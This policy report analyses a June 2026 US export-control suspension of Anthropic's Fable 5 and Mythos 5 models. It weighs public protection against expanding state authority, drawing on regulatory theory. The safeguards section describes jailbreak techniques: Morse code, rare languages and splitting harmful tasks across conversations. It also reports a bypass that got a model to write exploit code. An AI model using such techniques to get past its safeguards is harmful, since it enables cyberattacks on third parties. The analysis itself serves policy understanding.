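# Government Suspension of Released Frontier AI Models: Public Protection or Expansion of State Authority

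## How a released AI model can be withdrawn, and by whom

A post-release restriction is any government act that removes, limits or sets conditions on access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model that people are already using. A suspension is a temporary restriction that officials can reverse. In 2023 an order from Italy's data-protection authority led OpenAI to block its chatbot ChatGPT there for about four weeks, and several governments have since acted against other chatbots. The largest case came in June 2026, when a US export-control order led another American company, Anthropic, to disable two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days. People disagree about whether such acts protect the public from dangerous products, give officials a lasting say over who can release and use AI, or both.

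### Where the model runs

The models in dispute are general-purpose, meaning they can write text and computer code, read images and operate a computer instead of doing one fixed job. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability when it is released. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, explains that developers train a model by passing data through layers of simple connected units. Over weeks or months, an algorithm corrects the model's mistakes by adjusting the strengths of the connections, which engineers call weights. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few companies do it, and a government that wants to control frontier models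 has only those companies to deal with.

Most people use AI models without handling the weights. A question typed into ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude app travels over the internet to a data centre, where the model computes an answer that a server sends back. Businesses send requests to the same model from their own software through an application programming interface (API). Bengio and colleagues sort models by how much access outsiders get, and the level of access largely determines who can end it.

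| Level of access | What a user can do | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted app | Type requests into an app or website (Midjourney v7) | The developer |
| API | Send requests from other software (Claude 4) | The developer, or a cloud company that resells access |
| API with fine-tuning | Also retrain the model for a particular need (GPT-5) | The developer, or a cloud company that resells access |
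| Open weights | Download the model and run it anywhere (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) | Nobody, once copies are in circulation |

A hosted model can be shut off within hours because every request passes through machines that the developer or its cloud partners control. Users have no copies to recall. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. In the June 2026 case, the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company announced the shutdown the same day and left its other models running.

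A host can cut off access quickly, but an order aimed at one group can shut out far more people if the host can't identify that group's members. The order covered foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans as well.

None of this works on an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. Anyone with a copy can retrain it, remove its safety measures and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers post weights, can delete a model. Bengio and colleagues consider that a significant barrier to casual misusers, though a determined one can still find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats these hosting platforms as the place where oversight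 of open models happens. That seems right for inspection, because the technical reports and test results are posted there too, but a government can't use the platforms to disable copies that people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the spread of open weights as potentially quick and irreversible.

A ban on openness would also lose its benefits. Researchers can examine an open model directly, hospitals or law firms can run it without sending private data to a third party, and speakers of small languages can adapt it to their needs.

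Open models can limit the effect of withdrawing a hosted one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by six months to a year. If that lag holds, suspending a hosted model keeps its capabilities out of general circulation only for about that long. Theft could shorten the period, since a stolen copy of the weights is as hard to recall as a published one. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

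### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Developers offer a model to the public with safeguards meant to stop dangerous use. They train the model to refuse certain requests. They add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. They also search past traffic for patterns of misuse and close the accounts responsible.

When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic said in its launch announcement of 9 June 2026 that this happens in less than 5 percent of sessions. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, and Anthropic reserved it for a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Because the two products share the same weights, the case for releasing Fable 5 to everyone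 rests almost entirely on its classifiers and other safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a July release, describes a more elaborate arrangement. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation involves biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model trained for the purpose rates how dangerous the answer is and blocks it above a set level. On the two larger models in the family, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the answer partway through for a check. In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult examples, the monitoring flagged 94.8 percent of the risky biology cases and 80.6 percent of the cybersecurity ones. The other layers would have had to stop the remaining cases, including about a fifth of those involving cybersecurity.

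Developers could catch more harmful requests by making the classifiers more sensitive, but this would also block more homework, debugging and routine security work. Much of cybersecurity is dual use, so a defender looking for a flaw to fix types much the same request as an attacker looking for a way in. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and calls this band of requests a safety margin.

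A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Known techniques include writing the request in Morse code, asking in a language that was rare in the training data, and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces spread over several conversations. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of behaviours, and an attacker can reuse it without redesigning it for each request. OpenAI says it worries more about universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and finding a new trick for every step soon becomes impractical. Anthropic adds a category for minor jailbreaks, which reach only material that the safeguards block as a safety margin and that was unlikely to do harm.

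No leading developer promises a model that nobody can jailbreak. Anthropic calls full robustness "probably impossible", and OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks will likely exist for any model. Both companies have an interest in lowering expectations, but the British government's AI Security Institute has found much the same. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing up to late 2025, says testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. It also says they were getting harder to find. The expert time needed rose about fortyfold between two models released six months apart, although that comparison concerns biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas.

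Jailbreaks are hard to prevent partly because developers improve a model's resistance by attacking it and training it on the attacks that succeed, so they need an example of a failure before they can correct it. Attackers then look for methods that the examples don't include. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best jailbreak and blocking turned off, the model solved 83 percent of the tasks in a set of cybersecurity exercises. With the safeguards on, it solved 10 percent, and after further repairs it solved none. That last result applies to one attack and provides little evidence about attacks nobody has found yet. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large gain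 in about two months, but it still leaves roughly one request in twelve for the outer layers to catch.

If every model has jailbreaks, finding one does not by itself show that a model is more dangerous than others. Anthropic argued on the day of the June order that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The company was defending its own product, but the British results support the premise. They do not rule out government action on some jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak that opens up abilities found in no other tool adds more risk than a narrow one that yields what a free program already provides. Specialists call this added risk marginal risk. In June 2026, officials had no agreed scale for telling such cases apart. Anthropic published a draft of one in July, after the suspension had ended.

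### What governments can do after release

Governments can restrict a model already on the market in several ways, which differ in who must carry out the restriction and how much access remains.

- A suspension order directs the developer to withdraw access for a time. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic had this effect, and a US official confirmed the department as its sender to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).
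- A licence requirement lets access continue for those whom officials approve. Something close to this operated from 26 June 2026, when the US government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations.
- A national block closes the service to people in one country and leaves it running elsewhere, as with ChatGPT in Italy.
- Removal from app stores stops new downloads. South Koreans could not newly install the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek for some weeks in early 2025, though people who already had the app could go on using it.
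- A ban on government devices binds only the state's own staff. Australia imposed one on DeepSeek in February 2025.
- A "voluntary" request has no legal force of its own. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials told Anthropic in spring 2026 that they objected to a wider rollout of an earlier Mythos model.

"Voluntary" is in quotation marks because a company seldom knows what will follow if it declines. Officials reportedly objected to the Mythos expansion partly because they feared a shortage of computing power. An Anthropic spokesperson denied there was a shortage and described the talks as collaborative (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). At the time, the company was also fighting efforts to blacklist it from government business as a supply chain risk, even while the White House was negotiating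 to use its newest model (Axios, *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). A request can also turn into an order. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, the Commerce Department issued its June directive after Anthropic did not immediately fix the reported jailbreak and disable the model. CNAS notes that nobody had used export-control powers to restrict an AI model before.

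Governments have had to borrow such powers because few laws deal with stopping an AI system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when the system may resume.

Companies also withdraw access for their own reasons. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that it would remove the model from its subscription plans on 23 June and charge separately for it until it had more computing capacity. Subscribers would have lost a model they had been using under their plans, but no official had asked for the change. It is harder to tell whether a withdrawal is voluntary when a company pulls a product after a private call from a ministry, and outsiders may then have to rely on what the company and the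 ministry disclose.

Review before release is separate from withdrawal. Government scientists test a model, or officials ask for a delay, before the public receives it. In June 2026, OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, under protest. Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements and notes that the executive order on frontier AI signed that month expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. A mistaken withdrawal does more damage than a mistaken delay, because it breaks software and working routines that customers have already built, while a delay keeps them from a product they were hoping for. However, officials who act after release can draw on evidence from real use, which no laboratory test fully reproduces.

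### Protection and authority in the same act

Suspending a model can both protect the public and expand state power, so evidence for one need not count against the other. By the time the controls ended in the June 2026 case, Anthropic had improved safety by training a new classifier against the reported jailbreak. It had also promised the government expanded early access to future models for testing. That promise gave officials a larger part in later releases, which may also make those releases safer.

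A gain in authority does not prove a bad motive, either. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found that in about 80 percent of them nobody stopped the system. For informational, economic and societal harms, where a stop was possible but did not happen, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional. Some protection may require new government powers. Those powers become a worry when they outlast the danger that justified them and when no court or legislature can check their use. A government consolidates authority when it gains lasting power to decide who may release or use a model, especially where rules and review are weak.

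For each restriction, the report must establish whether it made the public safer than leaving the model available would have done, and whether it left the government with more lasting power over who may release or use such models. The answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other. Evidence about safety comes from what the jailbreak unlocked, what people could already do with other tools, and what happened to attackers and defenders while the model was unavailable. Evidence about government power comes from the legal basis of the order, the reasons officials gave, the chances of appeal, and the powers that remained afterwards.

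## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

### Two versions of one model

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, its classifiers also screened for distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers to train its own. Mythos 5 had no cybersecurity restrictions and was at first available only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure.

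Glasswing had begun in April with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces Glasswing's growth from 12 launch partners to about 40 more American software companies, and then to a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that the US administration approved. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Other outlets identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked.

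The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, some officials wanted to restrict Anthropic's models before anyone had reported a fault in the public model.

The US government knew about the launch in advance. Its officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had worked with Anthropic to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the release, for thousands of hours in total by the company's count. None of them found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic acknowledged that the British institute had made progress towards one in a brief first session. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and received no objection.

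*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times, cites people close to the matter who said that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it for launch. "Approved" may be too strong a word, because the executive order President Trump had signed a week before the launch gave officials no means of stopping a release. The agencies may simply have tested the model and raised no objection.

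### Amazon's report

Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 in the days after its release. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, belonged to Glasswing, and sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The researchers found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic and the administration disagree about how much danger this revealed. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon took its findings to Anthropic first, as does the Financial Times.

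The warning reached the government on Thursday, 11 June. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. He also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every frontier model worried him. Axios adds that at least five more companies contacted senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

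The Financial Times dates Jassy's conversations with officials to Friday, but several outlets put the first warning on Thursday. He may have spoken to officials on both days. It is also unclear whether Amazon volunteered the warning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that a source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of Fable 5. Amazon would say only that governments often consult it about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

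Officials have played down the call. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. At a congressional hearing in July, he declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the decision, in testimony reported by S&P Global (2026). He attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks. Both accounts can be true, since the warning may have prompted the evaluation. But unless officials had begun evaluating the risks before Amazon came forward, they had only about a day to do so.

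### The calls and the letter of 12 June

An administration official told Axios that colleagues spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, called a meeting of senior White House officials, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on several calls that Amazon had found a narrow bypass but not broken the safeguards as a whole. Politico reported that Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision.

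The two sides describe these conversations differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that weekend that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5, that Amodei refused, and that officials then reluctantly imposed the controls. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the order by promptly fixing the jailbreak or pausing the model. People close to Anthropic say the company received no earlier warning of a national security threat and few details when the warning came. They do not deny that Anthropic kept the model running while it argued its case.

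Much of the coverage mentions a 90-minute deadline, but outlets disagree about when it began. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The Decoder reports that the 90 minutes began with the formal letter, about four hours later. The earlier time is more plausible because Herrera and Nolan also place the ultimatum before the letter, and Anthropic has said that the order took effect immediately, which rules out a grace period. The deadline was probably for withdrawing the models without an order. The 90-minute figure comes mainly from people close to Anthropic.

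Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Amodei arrived at 5:21 pm. It was an "is informed" letter, which allows the department to immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company without public rulemaking. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main terms. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence before supplying Mythos or Fable "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located".

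The requirement applied to exports from the United States, re-exports between foreign countries, and transfers within a country. It also applied to deemed exports, the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. Lutnick made no exception for allied countries or for Anthropic's own staff. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and set out how to apply for a licence, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence services could use. Lawyers dispute whether those laws apply to a hosted AI model.

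### Why Americans lost access too

The published terms did not prohibit Anthropic from serving US citizens. US citizens lost access to both models because of how the order defined an export and how people use a hosted model.

The rule on deemed exports meant that Anthropic could not comply just by closing the service abroad, as it might have tried to do if the order had covered only foreign countries. OpenAI had taken a similar approach when it blocked ChatGPT in Italy alone. According to Harvard Law Review, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States may legally count as exporting it to that person's home country. A Canadian using Fable 5 in Chicago therefore posed the same legal problem as one using it in Toronto.

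To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to determine each user's nationality. An email address or payment card reveals little about citizenship, and an internet connection shows at best where a user is. When a company builds Fable 5 into its own product, the requests come from the company's software, and Anthropic may know nothing about the employee or client who typed them. For example, Legion LegalTech, an American firm that makes tools for lawyers, had staff in Canada.

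There was no time to build a system of checks because the order was already in force. A mistake could bring criminal charges, and each licence required its own application. Anthropic said Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people.

Mythos 5 had far fewer users, all in organisations that Anthropic had vetted, but these organisations also employ foreign nationals, as does Anthropic itself. On the first night, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the directive extended to the company's non-citizen employees. Anthropic decided that it could comply with certainty only by switching both models off for every customer.

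The worldwide shutdown was thus Anthropic's response to a narrower order, although officials may have wanted that result. In a post titled *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, a Wall Street Journal reporter described an exchange between Amodei and Lutnick on the Friday. Amodei said the ban meant Anthropic could not keep the model available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." This would fit the earlier calls, in which officials had asked for the model's withdrawal rather than passport checks. However, the evidence for this exchange is a short second-hand account of a private conversation.

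The shutdown took several hours. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's service notice, gives a time equivalent to 8:50 pm Eastern. About half an hour later, AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, if IsDown's copy of the AWS notice, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), uses the same time zone. By about 10 pm, users had lost access to Fable 5, which had been publicly available for a little over three days. The order did not cover the models of Anthropic's competitors.

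### From impasse to partial clearance

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, 14 June, and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. By Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement, according to Herrera and Nolan. It was unclear what Anthropic had to do. A US official told the Financial Times that fixing the jailbreak could resolve the dispute, and Sacks wrote that the matter should be easy to settle. Other press reports said officials were demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. By Thursday, 18 June, Politico was reporting work on a deal that would restore access and create a joint method for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

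Anthropic's own notices record no return of Fable 5 before 1 July and no nationality checks at any stage. Some online accounts wrongly say that the model returned on 18 June with such checks, and TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* likewise describes a restored Fable 5 with "nationality-based access controls". Herrera and Nolan found the government's controls still in force on the evening of 18 June, with no date for the model's return. Legion sued the government on 23 June because it could not use Fable 5, and The Next Web (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had turned both models off for every customer.

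The first real change came on Friday, 26 June, two weeks after the order, when Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. He said that talks had yielded "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported more than 100 such partners, including major companies and government agencies.

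Lutnick also solved, for this group, the problem that had forced the shutdown. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the organisations on an attached list, Annex A, or their foreign employees. It could also give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff again. Anthropic could now check whether an organisation was on the list instead of checking the citizenship of each person who worked there. Lutnick kept the right to alter the list at any time.

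Mythos 5, the least restricted version, therefore came back before Fable 5, which had the strongest safeguards. That order makes sense if the main concern was who could use the model, since Mythos 5 went only to organisations the government had approved, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Lutnick's letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, and Glasswing members outside the United States still had no access to Mythos 5. The European Commission, which had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, had been assessing what the directive meant for its citizens.

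### The end of the controls

The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned to the Claude app and Anthropic's API on 1 July, and Anthropic said it would restore the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
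| 9 June to the evening of 12 June | General public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations and their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | General public | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other Glasswing partners |

Fable 5 was available to its users again, but some Mythos 5 partners still lacked access after the export controls ended. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the wider group of American and foreign partners. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) nonetheless reported that both models were available again to their respective users.

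Claude app subscribers' plans were due to include Fable 5 until 22 June, so they also lost the last ten days of that access. When the model returned, they could use up to half of their weekly usage allowance on it until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits.

Anthropic described only one technical change in detail, the new classifier, which it trained while working with the government. It says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find the old safeguards strong, that would be awkward for the department, which had restricted the model while they were in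 use. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and the company had good reason to make it as favourable as possible.

Besides promising the government early access to future models, Anthropic agreed to work with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and later models and to tell them about malicious activity, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw Lutnick's final letter for Reuters. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

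The original order concerned access by foreign nationals, yet Anthropic announced no new way of identifying them when Fable 5 returned to users worldwide. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that evening that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet the department's concerns, particularly about foreign access. Judging by the public announcements, the fix addressed the jailbreak, and the nationality rule had been the means of taking the model offline.

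### What the public record leaves out

Anthropic, officials and reporters who saw the letters agree on the launch, the order, the shutdown and the models' two-stage return. Anthropic itself links the order to Amazon's findings. Accounts differ on what each side told the other on 12 June, how serious the bypass was, and whether Amazon's warning or a separate government assessment led to the decision.

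Just Security noted that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis when it issued the order. Copies soon circulated, and *Why Commerce’s Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed* (Phillips-Robins, 2026) discussed the full text by about 17 June. A day later, members of the House of Representatives wrote to the Commerce Department to ask about the order. They relied on public accounts and conversations with experts even to describe what kind of order it was (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

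The leaked letters contain the terms but little of the evidence. At the July hearing, Kessler said that assessing models was CAISI's job and that, unlike a licence application, an "is informed" letter did not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. S&P Global's account of his testimony includes no assessment findings. Amazon's report reached outsiders mainly through Anthropic, which gave it to at least one independent security expert, Katie Moussouris, and later summarised it in its own defence.

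These records establish the order of events, the terms of each letter and the length of the suspension, but they cannot establish why officials acted. A warning on Thursday and an order on Friday are consistent with officials fearing an imminent attack, but also with officials who already distrusted Anthropic, after months of conflict over military use of its models, and had been waiting for a reason to act.

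It is hard to tell from the chronology whether the shutdown prevented any harm. On 12 June, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said nobody had shown the company a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique Amazon found, but Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company.

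## Two explanations of a shutdown and what each predicts

The events of June 2026 fit several explanations of why officials acted. Economists, historians and lawyers have debated the same question about older industries for decades. Governments may restrict a business because it endangers people, because somebody influential gains from the restriction, or because officials seldom give up authority once they have it. Each explanation predicts different findings from an investigation after a shutdown.

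### When the developer does not pay for misuse

The public-interest account of regulation starts from a gap between private and social cost. Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a model and uses it to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital and its patients bear the loss, while the developer keeps the subscription fee. Economists call a loss to people outside the transaction an externality. A developer that does not pay for such losses will spend too little to prevent them, and a government can help by making it spend more or by stopping the sale.

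*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists hacking among the externalities of AI and notes that recent frontier models have lowered the effort, cost and skill needed for an attack. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the related case of firms that deploy AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In the model, a firm cuts its spending on checks to the lowest feasible level as the amount it expects to pay when its agents fail approaches zero.

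Lawsuits could close the gap if developers could afford the damages. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which companies could survive a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover. On 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, many start-ups could not, and Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to by raising more money. Yet Trout, who works for an AI insurer, concluded that inability to pay was not the main problem, and that the race for market share mattered at least as much. Trout also distinguished accidents that hurt a firm's customers from accidents that hurt strangers. Unhappy customers can switch to another firm, but victims of a cyberattack may not be customers of the firm whose model was used.

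Developers sometimes take precautions without being told to. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models had crossed danger thresholds, so they added stronger safeguards. But companies' voluntary safety frameworks vary in scope and enforceability, and policymakers have little access to information about how developers test their models.

This argument supports some government action, but not a suspension in particular, because taxes, stricter liability or compulsory insurance would also make developers pay for more of the harm. A suspension is faster, since a lawsuit takes years and an attacker with a working method may need only days. A public-interest defence of a shutdown therefore depends heavily on urgency.

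Whether officials could act later may also matter. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should preserve their ability to restrain AI because some developments are almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. The argument fits a jailbroken hosted model less well. Barnett's proposed rules would let people keep using systems that already existed, which Barnett did not consider catastrophically dangerous. Officials can also have a hosted model withdrawn later, although they cannot undo the harm attackers cause before then.

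### Stigler on who gains from regulation

The Chicago economist George Stigler thought the public-interest account explained little of what regulators did. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Only the state can lawfully coerce people, so firms want its help to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, suppress substitute products and fix prices. A small group can win these favours because each member stands to gain a lot and will reward politicians with votes and money, while ordinary voters each lose too little to have a good reason to study the matter.

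In one test, Stigler examined state weight limits on trucks, which by 1930 were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with trains. Across the country, he found higher limits where farms had more trucks, where railway journeys were longer and trucks were less of a threat, and where roads were better. These factors accounted for about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Since the public had an interest in protecting weak roads, the results suggest mixed motives.

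Stigler also judged motives by the policies governments chose. Defenders of American quotas on imported oil could say that the country needed its own supply in wartime. Stigler replied that a tariff would have served that aim at lower cost and sent the profits to the Treasury instead of the refiners. Similarly, if a narrower measure against an AI model would have stopped an attack, the choice of a broader one needs another explanation, though it could be an innocent one such as haste.

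The June order harmed a company that had not asked for it, so it does not fit easily with Stigler's theory. He regarded burdensome rules as exceptional but thought the same theory could explain them, as when railways used the state against trucks. Someone applying his theory would therefore look at Anthropic's competitors more than at the officials who signed the order.

Critics mainly reply that Stigler claimed too much. A ProMarket essay written fifty years after his article lists this first among five core weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, credit him with undermining the idea that regulation arises solely to advance the public interest, which is a narrower result than showing that it never arises for that purpose. The economist Sam Peltzman has since offered a milder version of Stigler's theory, according to Conversable Economist's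 *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). A safety rule can do good overall and still favour large firms. For instance, American drug-approval rules impose costs that established companies can bear far more easily than small innovators.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this tradition to technology companies, which often help write the rules they call for and can turn public fear into protection from competitors. Even Anthropic could eventually gain this way if governments responded to the June dispute by requiring long, expensive tests before every release, because the largest developers could most easily afford them.

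### Higgs on powers that outlast an emergency

Stigler treated the state mostly as a tool of private groups. The economic historian Robert Higgs gave officials a larger role. His book *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) attributes much of the growth of the US government to a series of national crises. According to a summary by the Independent Institute, where Higgs has been a senior fellow, each crisis weakened barriers to government growth and had lasting effects.

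In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, Higgs (2009) divides the ratchet effect, his term for the lasting growth of government after a crisis, into five phases: normal times, rapid expansion, a settled period of emergency rule, retrenchment, and normal times again. Officials give up some power during retrenchment, but government still ends up larger than it would have been if it had kept growing at the old rate. A partial retreat is therefore compatible with the theory, and anyone testing it must estimate how large government would have become without the crisis.

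In Higgs's account, frightened people demand that the government "do something", and officials revive plans that opponents had blocked. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 consisted mostly of provisions the Justice Department had long wanted. When the danger passes, agencies look for new work, as the War Finance Corporation did when it turned from funding war industries during the First World War to financing exports. Beneficiaries also fight harder to keep an advantage than they would have to get it, and later officials can cite an emergency measure as a precedent.

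For AI, precedent may matter more than new agencies or budgets. An order suspending a model costs the government little, because the developer and its users bear most of the expense, and officials can reuse the wording of a letter that worked. But Higgs based the theory on wars and depressions, and a dispute over one company's product may lack the public alarm that overcomes ordinary opposition.

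*Accommodating Emergencies*, by the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule (2003), is the main reply to ratchet theories. It objects that these theories lack a mechanism that would let executive power rise but not fall. Posner and Vermeule think long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power better than repeated emergencies do. They were criticizing claims about lost constitutional protections, whereas Higgs writes largely about control of the economy, and his account of self-preserving agencies does supply a mechanism of sorts. Their point about long-term trends is harder to answer, because governments would probably have sought more control over frontier AI in 2026 even if nobody had jailbroken Fable 5.

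Lasting change can also be an improvement. Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, note that the attacks of 11 September 2001 showed that airline security procedures relied on a false assumption that hijackers would not undertake suicide missions. Stricter security afterwards could reflect better information, and a serious jailbreak might likewise give officials accurate information about AI safeguards.

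Researchers trying to measure the ratchet have trouble separating growth during a crisis from growth that lasts after it. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect* found that regulatory restrictions in US states grew by 0.41 percent between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72 percent between 2020 and 2021. The COVID-19 pandemic was still under way in 2021, so these figures cannot show which restrictions states kept after it ended.

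Comparisons between countries suggest that the rules for ending an emergency matter most. In Israel, emergency regulations lapse after three months unless the Knesset, the parliament, extends them, and the Knesset can renew the state of emergency each year. An expiry date does little if legislators extend it out of habit, and *Permanent Emergency* finds that renewal in Israel has become routine. The paper treats Germany as a partial counterexample because its constitution includes a more deliberate attempt to provide a way out of an emergency.

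### The arguments in premises

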